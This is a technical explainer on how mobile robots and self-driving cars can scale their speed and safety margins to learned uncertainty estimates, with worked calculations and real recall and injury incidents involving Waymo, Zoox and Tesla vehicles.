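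Gibson and colleagues replaced most of these limits but kept a few where they knew their models were unreliable. For example, errors in judging overgrown slopes made the vehicle too aggressive, so its speed limit falls from 6 to 2 m/s as its sideways tilt rises from about 9 to 17 degrees. A direct rule seems well suited here because it works even if the planner's estimates are wrong.

### Making speed costly when a collision is possible

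Instead of correcting the planner's speed afterwards, engineers can give the planner a reason to choose a lower one. Kahn and colleagues did this by adding a collision term to the cost of each candidate movement:

cost = task cost + P × λ_COLL × v²

P is the pessimistic collision probability defined earlier, and λ_STD now denotes its caution gain λ. The weight λ_COLL sets how much a collision matters compared with the task. Because impact energy grows with v², the collision term is proportional to the expected impact energy if P is correct.

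A simplified version shows how this cost affects speed. Suppose the robot's task is to drive at a target speed v*, its task cost is the squared difference from that speed, and P stays the same at every speed:

cost = (v − v*)² + λ_COLL × P × v²

The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero:

2(v − v*) + 2 × λ_COLL × P × v = 0

which gives

v = v* / (1 + λ_COLL × P)

Suppose the target speed is 1.6 m/s, which Kahn and colleagues used for their real drone, and λ_STD is 2, which they also used. Let λ_COLL be 10 and the mean logit be −4, which corresponds to a 1.8% chance of collision. The preferred speed then depends on how much the networks disagree.

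| Standard deviation of the logits | Pessimistic probability | Preferred speed | Impact energy compared with 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.36 m/s | 72% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 1.09 m/s | 46% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.73 m/s | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.27 m/s | 3% |
| 3 | 88% | 0.16 m/s | 1% |

The average prediction is the same in every row, so the whole difference in speed comes from disagreement between the networks. Most of the slowing happens before the standard deviation reaches 2, because the sigmoid flattens after that.

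The robot slows down because the collision penalty grows with v². If the penalty were the same at every speed and P were fixed, driving more slowly would not reduce it, and the robot would keep going at 1.6 m/s. But the v² also makes the penalty for a very slow collision almost zero, so even at P = 1, when the robot is certain to crash, the preferred speed is 1.6 / 11, or about 0.15 m/s. That is reasonable for a bump against a wall, but at the top of a stairwell the robot would need a separate rule that makes it stop.

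This formula is only an illustration. Kahn and colleagues' planner instead calculates the cost of each movement in a fixed set, where each movement has a constant speed, and picks the one with the lowest cost. The drone chooses from 190 straight flights and the model car from 49 curves. Each candidate has its own P, which changes the behaviour in two ways.

A slow candidate has a lower v² and usually a lower P too, because it covers less ground. The real drone's predictions cover the next 1.5 seconds. In that time it flies 2.4 metres at 1.6 m/s but only 0.4 metres at 0.27 m/s, so an obstacle 2 metres away affects P only for the fast candidates.

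The planner can also turn instead of slowing down. Suppose the networks disagree about what is straight ahead, as in the row with a standard deviation of 2, but agree that the path 30 degrees to the left is clear, with a logit of −7. Flying straight ahead at the preferred 0.27 m/s has a cost of 2.13. Turning left at the full 1.6 m/s has a cost of 0.71, made up of 0.69 for leaving the intended direction and 0.02 for the collision risk, so the drone turns left at full speed.

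The penalty λ_COLL × P expresses a planning preference and is not a calibrated probability. Although P is called a probability, a value of 50% doesn't mean that half of such movements end in a crash. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the same point about planners that penalize uncertainty when a robot pushes objects, where the penalty is not a calibrated probability of success. A developer can't use these numbers to set an acceptable crash rate and has to measure how the robot behaves with them.

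### Uncertainty that matters only near obstacles

Kahn and colleagues' collision predictor does not estimate how precisely the robot will follow its path. Imprecise path following is a large source of error at high speed, because a vehicle can slide or turn later than planned. Gibson and colleagues found it difficult to tune a penalty on uncertainty about the vehicle's future position. Large uncertainty is unavoidable at high speed, and it is harmless in an open field.

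<br>

Their planner instead evaluates each candidate movement under several possible outcomes. A learned model predicts the vehicle's position, heading and speed over the next 5 seconds and estimates how far off each could be. The planner takes the predicted state and eight variations, spread out in proportion to the uncertainty, then calculates the cost of all nine and uses the highest. The parameter c_σ, normally 2, acts as the caution gain by setting how far apart the variations are.

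Suppose a gap leaves half a metre of clearance on each side. At low speed, the model's sideways error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so with c_σ = 2 the variations lie 0.2 metres to either side and fit through. At high speed, the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, and the variations at 0.6 metres hit the edges, so the planner has to slow down or go around. In an open field, the same variations hit nothing, and the vehicle keeps its speed.

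Many planners add a cost for each moment that the vehicle spends on risky ground, which can undermine this caution by rewarding a fast crossing. If risky ground costs 1 point per tenth of a second, crossing 10 metres of it costs 50 points at 2 m/s but only 10 points at 10 m/s. Gibson and colleagues multiply the cost of each moment by the distance the vehicle covers in it, so both crossings cost the same. They also multiply the penalties for hazards on the ground by speed, which gives the slower crossing the lower cost.

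The planner also applies the stopping-distance principle. It treats any space that the sensors haven't measured well as a deadly obstacle. Its 5-second horizon is longer than the vehicle needs to stop from top speed, so it must always have a plan that avoids such space. This was the main limit on speed on open trails, and Gibson and colleagues expect that denser laser measurements would let the vehicle drive faster with the same planner.

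They tested the effect of the caution gain, c_σ, by driving the same trails twice. On a 1.92-kilometre stretch, the vehicle averaged 9.5 m/s with c_σ = 2 and 10.75 m/s with c_σ = 1. On another stretch of about a kilometre, it averaged 10.3 m/s and 11 m/s, respectively. Halving c_σ raised the speed by 13% on the first stretch and 7% on the second. These results show that c_σ controls the speed, but with only one run at each setting, they can't show how much safer the slower setting is.

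The evidence on safety is anecdotal. The vehicle slowed and drove through a narrow gap between a tree and a ditch more than a metre deep, where it had rolled over in earlier experiments without uncertainty-based planning. Gibson and colleagues also report that the vehicle drives faster overall with the new planner than it did under the old speed rules.

Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that their model mainly estimates aleatoric uncertainty. It learns how much the vehicle's motion typically varies and doesn't take the appearance of the ground into account. When the vehicle drove into a muddy field, the model did not predict the slides, and the vehicle reached a sideways speed of about 5 m/s. It hit nothing, and the planner kept a wide margin on the side towards which it was sliding. But the vehicle responded only after it had begun to slide, not when it approached the unfamiliar mud. To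 slow down for unfamiliar ground, a robot also needs an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which Gibson and colleagues suggest obtaining by using their model as one member of an ensemble.

### Falling back on the ability to stop

A robot can also combine what it has learned with a rule that needs no training data. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy (2015), in *Bayesian Learning for Safe High-Speed Navigation in Unknown Environments*, did this with a model car that maps its surroundings with a laser scanner. A conventional planner allows only movements that leave the car able to stop within the free space it has already seen. This planner slows the car from 4 to 1 m/s as it approaches a blind corner. Its rule is the stopping-distance limit from above, with d set to the distance to the edge of the known map.

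As in Richter's later thesis, an estimated collision probability replaces the strict rule:

collision probability = (α + C) / (α + β + N)

N is the number of training examples that resemble the current situation, with closer matches counting more, and C is the number of those that led to a collision. Similarity depends on four quantities: the distance to the nearest known obstacle, the average open distance ahead, the length of the straight free path and the car's speed. The constants α and β represent a total of five imaginary examples, which form the Bayesian prior. The prior probability of collision is zero if the car could stop within known free space and above zero otherwise.

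Suppose a fast turn around a blind corner doesn't leave enough room to stop, and the prior has α = 4 and β = 1. In a familiar kind of hallway, the car has 100 similar examples (N), of which 2 led to a collision (C). The estimated probability of collision is 6/105, or about 6%. In an unfamiliar forest, N is only 0.1 and C is zero, so the estimate is 4/5.1, or 78%. If the car took the same turn in the forest slowly enough to be able to stop, the estimate would be zero.

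The planner minimizes travel time plus the collision penalty, J_c, multiplied by the probability of a collision. If the fast turn saves 0.4 seconds and J_c is 1 second, the car takes the turn in the hallway, where the expected penalty is 0.06 seconds, but not in the forest, where it is 0.78 seconds. As the amount of relevant data falls toward zero, the planner gradually comes to behave like the conventional one.

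To measure the benefit, Richter and colleagues ran 1,600 simulations in 25 randomly generated hallway maps, with training data from a separate hallway of the same kind. They compared each run's speed with the conventional planner's in the same map. At J_c = 0.25, around the lowest penalty at which the simulated cars stopped crashing, the learned planner was about 80% faster. On average it exceeded the limit set by the stopping distance by 5.75 metres. The planner was just as fast without the prior, so the 80% gain reflects good training data in a familiar setting rather than caution.

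The prior made a difference in maps that combined hallways with forest, where the planner had training data only for the hallways. All 25 runs with the prior reached the goal, compared with 12% of the runs without it. Without the prior or any relevant data, the planner gave every movement a collision probability of 50%. That added the same penalty to every option, so the car accelerated to full speed and crashed among the trees. A high uncertainty estimate doesn't slow a robot down if both the estimate and the penalty for a collision are the same at every speed. Under Kahn and colleagues' cost function, the same 50% would have favoured slow movements because the collision penalty scales with v².

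These results strongly support the fallback, though 25 runs without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 11%. Richter and colleagues report that the real car completed a course through a cluttered laboratory in 11.5 seconds with the learned planner and 23.7 seconds with the conventional one. In a university building, the number of similar examples fell from about 100 in the hallways to almost zero in large open areas, which the car got through using only the prior.

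The fallback depends on an accurate map. Richter and colleagues' formulation assumes a laser scanner without errors, but laser light can pass through glass. If the scanner detects the hallway behind a glass wall, it may mark the space as free, and the car would then calculate that it has room to stop when it doesn't. The four similarity measures have a related weakness. A glass corridor and a plain one can have the same distances and speed, so the car would count its data from ordinary hallways as relevant to the glass one.

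### Learned speed maps

Much recent off-road work predicts a suitable speed for each patch of ground. Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map*, trained a model to predict the range of speeds a robot could reach on a given type of terrain when told to drive at a certain speed. A robot may get through soft bushes at half speed but not over a fallen log. They turned these predictions into a route-planning map that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. In simulation, the robot reached its goals faster on average than one that planned using only expected speeds, and they could tune it to be slightly slower but more consistent.

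*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar prediction as a speed limit. Its network divides the 100 by 100 metre area around a full-size off-road vehicle into cells 0.4 metres wide and predicts how likely each of several speeds is in each cell. The network was trained on about four hours of expert driving. It learned to predict the expert's speed in the cells the expert crossed, and a speed of zero in a small sample of the cells the expert didn't cross.

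The vehicle can then drive at a chosen quantile of each prediction. Suppose the network gives a familiar stretch of trail a 10% chance of 3 m/s, an 80% chance of 4 m/s and a 10% chance of 5 m/s. For a patch of tall grass, it gives a 10% chance of 1 m/s, 20% of 2 m/s, 40% of 4 m/s and 30% of 6 m/s. The average speeds are almost the same, at 4.0 and 3.9 m/s, but the 20th percentile is 4 m/s on the trail and 2 m/s in the grass. A lower quantile therefore slows the vehicle mostly where the prediction is spread out, and choosing the quantile sets the caution gain.

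In Triest and colleagues' field tests, the vehicle drove at the average predicted speed, so the tests don't show whether setting speed from uncertainty helps. They used uncertainty to choose the route instead, by raising the cost of cells whose predicted cost was uncertain. The faster the vehicle was going, the more weight they gave to the worst predicted costs. On a snowy 1.4-kilometre course, the vehicle had two collisions without this adjustment and none with it, while its average speed fell from 4.79 to 4.49 m/s. They attribute the lower speed to the extra obstacles the vehicle had to avoid. The result is encouraging for uncertainty-aware route planning, though it appears to come from one run of each version.

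Noise in a speed map can also slow a vehicle well before it reaches the cell concerned. To be down to a speed c at a certain distance ahead, the vehicle has to satisfy

v·t + (v² − c²)/(2a) ≤ distance

Given the delivery robot's reaction time and brakes, a limit of 1.5 m/s on a cell 3 metres ahead lowers the robot's current permitted speed to 3.2 m/s. If the prediction for that cell fluctuates, the robot brakes and accelerates needlessly. Triest and colleagues saw this effect in their tests. They think training the network to fill in unseen parts of the map made its speed predictions steadier, which would explain why the versions trained this way drove faster.

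The spread in a speed map should be checked as carefully as any other uncertainty score. Experts drive at different speeds over similar ground for many reasons, such as an upcoming turn, so the spread learned from their speeds reflects those reasons as well as danger. Like the single-network variance that Kahn and colleagues rejected, the spread is not guaranteed to grow on unfamiliar terrain. Glaubit and colleagues trained a network to predict the highest safe speed and penalized predictions that were too fast more than ones that were too slow. This simpler safeguard shifts the predictions towards lower speeds without measuring their uncertainty, so it is closer to constant caution.

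A speed map also can't easily recommend speeds that are missing from its training data. *SALON* (2024) describes this problem for a vehicle that learns from its own driving how fast it can cross each kind of ground without shaking too much. If it has only driven slowly, it has no basis for predicting that a higher speed would be fine. The system therefore raises its risk tolerance a little when the vehicle is close to its speed limit and the ride is much smoother than required, and lowers it when the ride is too rough. This works because the vehicle can briefly exceed the shaking limit without much harm. A robot can't safely find its limit for collisions in the same way unless its first collisions are slow, which Kahn and colleagues designed their cost function to ensure.

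## When slowing down is not enough or makes things worse

Slowing down makes a robot safer only if it gives the robot better information, leaves it more time to react or makes an impact milder. Before linking speed to uncertainty, a developer should check that slowing down would do at least one of these and wouldn't create a new danger. If it would do none of them, the robot needs a different response.

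Better information is the least certain benefit of slowing down. If the delivery robot's camera takes 10 images per second, the robot gets an image every 15 centimetres at 1.5 m/s and every 5 centimetres at 0.5 m/s. The extra images help if the problem is noise, such as flickering light, because errors that vary from image to image average out. They help much less if the network's training data included no glass walls, because the network will probably make the same mistake in every image. Slowing down therefore does little to reduce epistemic uncertainty unless the view changes as the robot gets closer.

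Slowing down gives a robot more time, which helps only if the robot uses it to stop or turn. It makes an impact milder only if the force depends on the robot's speed. Slowing down has failed to help or has done harm in well-documented cases involving self-driving cars. There is no evidence that any of these cars scaled its speed to a learned uncertainty estimate, so the cases don't show how well uncertainty-scaled caution works.

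### When the danger lies in going forward

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph (64 km/h). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt.

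Waymo recalled the automated driving systems of 3,791 vehicles because, according to the recall report, a vehicle on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The car in the accident had detected the hazard, so a better detector alone would not have prevented the accident. Waymo doesn't explain in the report why the software kept the car moving.

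Slowing down makes sense in shallow water, where a fast car can lose its grip on the road, but it has almost no benefit in deep, moving water. The surface hides the road, so approaching slowly may not reveal the depth. The extra time doesn't help if the car keeps driving forward. Once the car is afloat, the force of the current on it doesn't depend on how fast it drove in.

A planner can represent this difference by splitting the loss from a failure into two parts:

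expected loss = P × (L₀ + L₁ × v²)

The expected loss from going ahead is P × (L₀ + L₁ × v²), where P is the probability that the way ahead is impassable and v is the speed. L₁ × v² is the loss that grows with speed, such as damage from hitting a wall. L₀ is the loss that stays the same at any speed, such as losing a car in a flood. The cost function that Kahn and colleagues used has only the L₁ × v² term, so it would give almost no penalty to a robot that entered deep water slowly enough.

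With L₀ included, even the slowest crossing has an expected loss of P × L₀, so the car should turn back whenever that is greater than the loss from a detour. For example, if losing the car is as bad as making 5,000 detours, it should turn back whenever P is above 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. An ensemble of five networks can't reliably tell a risk of 0.02% from one of 0.1%, so a fixed rule such as "never enter standing water of unknown depth" is probably safer than a finely tuned penalty.

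On the day of the incident, Waymo applied an interim measure to all the affected vehicles. It restricted when and where they could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding. These restrictions should prevent many such incidents, but they work only where Waymo anticipates a flood. A car that meets unexpected water, say from a burst main on a dry day, could still slow down and drive in.

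Waymo said it was working on additional software safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*). In a letter of 11 May, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to file an amended report describing it (*ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, 2026).

Another Waymo recall shows that avoiding one danger can lead a car into another. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, which Waymo submitted to NHTSA in July 2026, its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards and sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone. Driving more slowly would have given the cars more time to react to workers and equipment, but they would still have been driving where they shouldn't have been.

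### When other people expect the robot to keep moving

Slowing down can also be dangerous. Lütjens and colleagues built on Kahn and colleagues' method but chose not to multiply the uncertainty penalty by speed, because "simply stopping or reducing one's velocity is not always safe". They gave highways and adversarial agents as examples. Their planner steers away from uncertain regions instead.

They didn't test this argument, but simple calculations support both examples. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s stays ahead of someone chasing it on foot at 1.4 m/s, perhaps to damage it. If the pursuer's odd behaviour makes the robot more uncertain and the robot slows to 0.5 m/s, a pursuer who starts 3 metres behind catches it in just over 3 seconds.

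On a highway, the danger comes from the vehicle behind. Suppose a car slows from 30 to 20 m/s, and the driver behind brakes equally hard but starts 1.5 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by

lost gap = reduction in speed × reaction time = 10 × 1.5 = 15 metres

If the gap was smaller than that, the cars collide. How hard the front car brakes affects how bad the collision can be. While both cars are slowing down, the difference between their speeds is at most

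speed difference = deceleration × reaction time

The rear car is at most 1.5 m/s faster than the car in front if that car brakes gently at 1 m/s², but can be 9 m/s faster if it brakes hard at 6 m/s². The impact can then have 36 times the energy. Gentle braking also gives the driver behind a chance to avoid the collision by braking harder than the car in front. A robot that slows down only because its predictions are uncertain should brake gradually, and keep hard braking for obstacles it has detected in its path. Its uncertainty estimate must rise early enough to leave room for gradual braking.

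Despite this objection, Kahn and colleagues' choice was still reasonable for their own robots, because the drone and the model car had no traffic behind them and the researchers wanted slow collisions during training. But whether to scale speed depends on who else is around, and a penalty based only on the robot's own speed leaves that out.

### Injuries from unnecessary braking

Test vehicles from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, braked unexpectedly in two incidents, and motorcyclists were hurt when they ran into the back of them. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. According to NHTSA's chronology of one collision, a motorcycle manoeuvred around other traffic, came up quickly behind the Zoox vehicle and crossed from the left to the right of its lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard.

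Braking is a poor response to a threat from behind. It gives the car no useful time, and it makes an impact more severe by increasing the difference in speed between the two vehicles. If a motorcycle at 20 m/s hits a car moving at 15 m/s, the difference is 5 m/s. If the car has braked to 5 m/s, the difference is 15 m/s and the impact has nine times the energy.

The other trigger was a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk, Claims Journal (2025) reported. Zoox recalled 258 driving systems in March 2025, although it had already updated its driverless fleet by November 2024, according to NHTSA's recall notice. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it said the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". The agency also cited Zoox's data showing that the update had resolved the problem.

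Unexplained braking doesn't always lead to a crash. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) summarizes a February 2022 to June 2026 investigation of about 695,000 Teslas. The agency received 1,182 complaints and the manufacturer reported 25,731 incidents, but the agency counted no crashes or injuries. It closed the case because of the low demonstrated hazard and a steep fall in reports, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. Crashes may have been avoided partly because the cars had drivers who could press the accelerator, a correction that isn't available to a robot without a driver.

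Braking can also injure the people inside the vehicle. In 2026, TechCrunch reported on US Occupational Safety and Health Administration injury records for test drivers in Waymo and Zoox vehicles. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Eleven of the 2025 injuries were to employees of Transdev, a contractor that supplies test drivers to Waymo, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. Most of those eleven involved aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason.

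A robotaxi that brakes suddenly for a false detection can hurt someone even when it hits nothing. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports TechCrunch's finding that sudden braking was the most common cause of injury and that the cars were often reacting to debris that wasn't there. Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch that their vehicles were still braking too hard in July 2026. The figures don't include the distance driven, so they don't give an injury rate, and the records are incomplete because the reporting rules are narrow. Some of the braking may also have prevented a collision.

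Uncertainty scores produce false alarms. In Lao Beyer and Karaman's test, more than half of the runs with the highest scores would have succeeded. If a robot brakes hard whenever such a score rises, most of the braking may be unnecessary, and each time it puts the people in and behind the robot at risk.

Stopping completely removes a robot's kinetic energy, but the stopped robot can block an ambulance or force other drivers to swerve. Engadget reports that a malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road. It also describes research from the University of California, Irvine, which found that self-driving cars often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside.

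### Longer exposure to people who cross its path

Even where nobody is following closely, a slow robot spends longer in places where others may run into it. Suppose the delivery robot crosses a 6-metre junction between two corridors, and one person enters the junction every 10 seconds on average, at random times. The table uses the same reaction time and braking deceleration as before (0.3 seconds and 2 m/s²) and ignores the robot's length.

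| | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the junction | 4 s | 12 s |
| Average number of people arriving | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Chance that at least one person arrives | 33% | 70% |
| Stopping distance | 1.01 m | 0.21 m |
| Energy of an impact with something stationary | 100% | 11% |

Three times as many people arrive during the slow crossing, but the robot can stop for them in about a fifth of the distance. To compare the two effects, suppose that people step into the robot's path at random points ahead of it, and that it hits those who appear within its stopping distance. If q is the number of people who appear per metre of path per second, L is the length of the crossing, t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration, then

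expected collisions = q × (L / v) × (v × t + v² / (2a)) = q × L × (t + v / (2a))

Slowing from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s lowers the value in the last pair of brackets from 0.675 to 0.425 seconds. The robot therefore has 37% fewer collisions, even though its stopping distance falls by 79%. Driving even more slowly doesn't shorten the reaction time t, so the reduction in collisions can't exceed 56%. A robot that takes 1.5 seconds to react would have only 13% fewer collisions at the lower speed. An uncertainty estimate that takes long to compute adds to the reaction time and so reduces the benefit of slowing down.

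The slow crossing still looks better in this calculation, particularly since its impacts are much milder. The result reverses if braking doesn't help, for example when the main danger is a cyclist who comes from the side and doesn't notice the robot. Crossing slowly triples the number of these collisions because the robot is in the way for three times as long, and their severity depends mostly on the cyclist's speed.

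A planner that predicts only a short time ahead can underestimate the risk of moving slowly. If the delivery robot predicted collisions over 1.5-second windows, as Kahn and colleagues' real drone did, it would need about 2.7 windows to cross the junction at 1.5 m/s and eight at 0.5 m/s. Suppose the chance of a collision is 1% per window at the higher speed and 0.5% at the lower one. Each window is half as risky at the lower speed, but the risk over the whole crossing is 3.9%, compared with 2.6% at the higher speed. The planner should therefore compare speeds by the risk over the whole crossing.

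The right correction depends on whether the hazard moves. Removing the reward for rushing over risky ground, as Gibson and colleagues did, makes sense for rocks and ditches, which stay where they are. At a junction, people keep arriving, so time spent there should carry its own penalty.

The robot can often avoid the trade-off by slowing down before the junction. If it waits at the edge for 5 seconds, looks both ways and then crosses at 1.5 m/s, it takes 9 seconds in total, compared with 12 for the slow crossing, and is in people's way for only 4 seconds. This works if the robot can see into both corridors from the edge without blocking either.

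### Choosing between slowing, steering, stopping and handing over

A developer can turn these considerations into a rule that the robot checks from top to bottom, using the first row that applies.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The robot has detected an obstacle in its path and can't safely steer around it | Brake as hard as necessary |
| The robot is already in a junction or in moving traffic, and the way out is clear | Keep moving until it is out of the way, then reassess |
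| Going forward could cause a severe loss at any speed, as with deep water or a stairwell | Take another route, or stop before the hazard |
| The predictions are unreliable in one direction and reliable in another | Steer towards the reliable side |
| Going slower would bring better information, more time or a milder impact, and wouldn't put others at risk | Slow down gradually |
| None of the above applies | Stop out of the way and hand over |

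Braking for a detected obstacle comes first because failing to brake would probably cause a collision, while braking only might cause a rear-end crash. Leaving a junction comes before general caution because a robot that becomes uncertain halfway across is usually safer on the far side than stopped in the middle. To count the way out as clear, the robot must have reliable predictions for it. Otherwise, it could drive out of the junction into a flood.

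To steer, the robot needs a separate uncertainty score for each possible movement, and it has to check the new path for other hazards, as Waymo's construction-zone recall illustrates. Slowing down needs a time limit. If the robot has crept forward for several seconds and its uncertainty hasn't fallen, it isn't getting the information it slowed down for, and it should stop and ask for help.

Handing over is useful only if the person or program taking over can do something the learned policy can't, such as recognizing that a shiny floor is wet. Handing over also takes time. If a remote operator needs 5 seconds to understand the situation, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s travels 7.5 metres before the operator takes control. Unless the uncertain area is farther away than that, the robot has to stop before it hands over.

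## Keeping more distance from what is poorly predicted

A robot that is unsure where a pedestrian will be in two seconds can plan a path that passes farther from her instead of slowing down. The safety margin is the extra distance the robot keeps beyond what her predicted position requires. If this margin grows with uncertainty, the robot stays farther from people who move erratically without taking wide detours around everyone else.

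Suppose the delivery robot, which is 0.6 metres wide, meets a person walking towards it down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide. If she takes up a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres, there are 1.2 metres between her and each wall. The robot takes up half of that, which leaves 0.6 metres of clearance whichever side of her it passes on. Whether that is enough depends on how the robot converts uncertainty into distance.

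### Subtracting standard deviations from the predicted distance

The most direct conversion changes the planner's rule for acceptable paths. Instead of requiring that the predicted distance to an obstacle exceed some minimum, the planner requires

predicted distance − z × σ ≥ minimum distance

The robot keeps a margin of zσ from the person, where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction and z is the caution gain. Control engineers call this constraint tightening. With z = 2 and σ = 0.1 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres and the robot can pass the person on either side. With the same z, no path remains once σ exceeds 0.3 metres. At σ = 0.35 metres, for example, the robot would need a margin of 0.7 metres.

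If the errors follow a bell curve and the planned path runs exactly along the limit, z = 2 leaves a 2.28% chance that the true distance is below the minimum. This is the risk for one constraint at one moment. If the path runs along the limit for 30 planning steps, the total risk is between 2.28%, when the errors at all the steps rise and fall together, and 68%, the sum of the separate risks.

Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, apply this rule to errors in predicting the robot's own motion. They obtain σ from a Gaussian process, a model that makes predictions from similar past measurements and gives each prediction its own standard deviation. For a quantity with a standard deviation of 1 before any measurement, a single measurement with a noise level of 0.1 reduces the variance to

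variance = 1 − k² / (1 + 0.1²), with k = e^(−d²/2)

where d is how much the current conditions differ from the measured ones, in units that the engineer chooses or fits to data. The standard deviation is 0.1 at d = 0, 0.8 at d = 1 and almost 1 at d = 3. It therefore rises in unfamiliar conditions by construction, which ordinary neural networks don't guarantee. But the model can only recognize unfamiliarity in its own inputs. The inputs for Hewing and colleagues' miniature race cars were three measures of the car's motion and its two control signals, so a wet patch of track would look familiar to the model until the car's motion changed.

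The race-car planner narrows the track by one standard deviation, measured in the direction where the car's position is most uncertain. If that direction points at the edge of the track and the planned path touches the narrowed limit, the car has about a 16% chance of being over the edge at that moment. The planner looks 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead but narrows the track for only the first 20 steps (0.4 seconds). Hewing and colleagues did this to keep the car from driving too conservatively. The planner replans every 20 milliseconds, so it can usually correct a plan before the car reaches the later steps.

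During 20 laps with the original controller, the car had several small collisions with the track boundaries. It drove much more consistently with the new controller, and its average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds. But the Gaussian process also cut the average prediction error by more than half, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the margin rather than the better model.

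### Noticing that a person isn't moving as predicted

A robot has no comparable measurements for a person it has just met, but it can watch how well its predictions fit her movements. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from a common model in which a person walks towards a goal and prefers short routes. The model gives each possible step a probability proportional to

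e^(β × Q), with Q = −(length of the step + distance left to the goal)

With a high β, the model predicts that she will almost certainly take the most direct step. As β approaches zero, all steps become equally likely. Other researchers treat β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its model, because someone who walks around a puddle that the robot can't see is behaving sensibly.

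Suppose her goal is 5 metres away and she can take a 1-metre step straight ahead or at 45 degrees to either side. The straight step leaves 4 metres to go, so Q is −5. A diagonal step leaves 4.35 metres, so Q is −5.35. The two values of β below are those Fisac and colleagues used for their comparison robots.

| Her next step | Probability with β = 10 | Probability with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 94% | 34% |
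| Diagonally left | 3% | 33% |
| Diagonally right | 3% | 33% |

The robot begins with a belief about which β is right, say 50% for each. After every step it applies Bayes' rule:

new belief in β = old belief in β × probability of the observed step under β / total

The total is the sum of the same product over all values of β, which makes the new beliefs add up to 100%. If she steps to the left, the belief in β = 10 falls to

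0.5 × 0.028 / (0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.331) = 8%

The robot then predicts her next step by averaging the two columns, weighted by its beliefs. If the same probabilities still apply, the chance of a diagonal step rises from 18% to 31% on each side. The prediction spreads to the right as well, even though she stepped left, because a low β means only that the model predicts her movements poorly. The robot regains confidence in the model more slowly than it loses it, and it takes three straight steps to raise the belief in β = 10 from 8% to above 50%.

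Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of β and gradually give less weight to old observations. Their planner rejects any position where the predicted chance of overlapping with the person is above 1%, so the robot keeps more distance from her as her predicted positions spread out.

They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying through the same space. They compared a drone that updated β with one that always used β = 10 and one that always used β = 0.05, a constant-caution baseline. When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three drones did about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that wasn't in the drone's model, the drone that updated β generally stayed farther from them than the other two and also reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal the drone didn't know about, it kept a similar distance but was several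 seconds faster.

This is good evidence that adapting the margin can beat a fixed one, although the recorded people couldn't react to the drone, and the safety measure was the closest distance rather than collisions. Oddly, the permanently cautious drone came closer to people than the adaptive one. Fisac and colleagues don't explain this, but a fixed probability threshold may be part of the reason. Their room was 3.66 metres square, and they defined a collision as the drone being inside a 0.3-metre square around the person. If a prediction spread the person's position evenly over the room, the chance of finding them in any given square of that size would be 0.7%, which is below the 1% threshold, so the planner would accept every position in the room.

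The real predictions were not that spread out, and the planner's allowance for the drone's own tracking errors makes the square larger. Still, a developer who uses a probability threshold should check that more uncertainty leads to more distance, as it always does with a margin of z × σ.

### Adjusting the margin from recent errors

Fisac and colleagues' method needs a model of what the person wants. A simpler method records how far off recent predictions were and sets the margin to cover most of those errors. This is a form of conformal prediction. The usual version assumes that conditions stay the same, but a pedestrian may change her behaviour when the robot comes near. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) therefore adjusts the margin as new errors come in.

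Suppose the developer wants the margin to be too small no more than 5% of the time. The robot keeps its last 30 prediction errors and starts with a working miss rate of 5%. It sets the margin to the 29th smallest error, because 95% of 30 is 28.5, rounded up. After each new observation, it updates the working rate:

new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

A miss, meaning that the latest error exceeded the margin, counts as 1, and a success counts as 0. The learning rate γ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 4.75 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.25 points. Nineteen successes therefore balance one miss, which matches the desired rate of one miss in 20 predictions.

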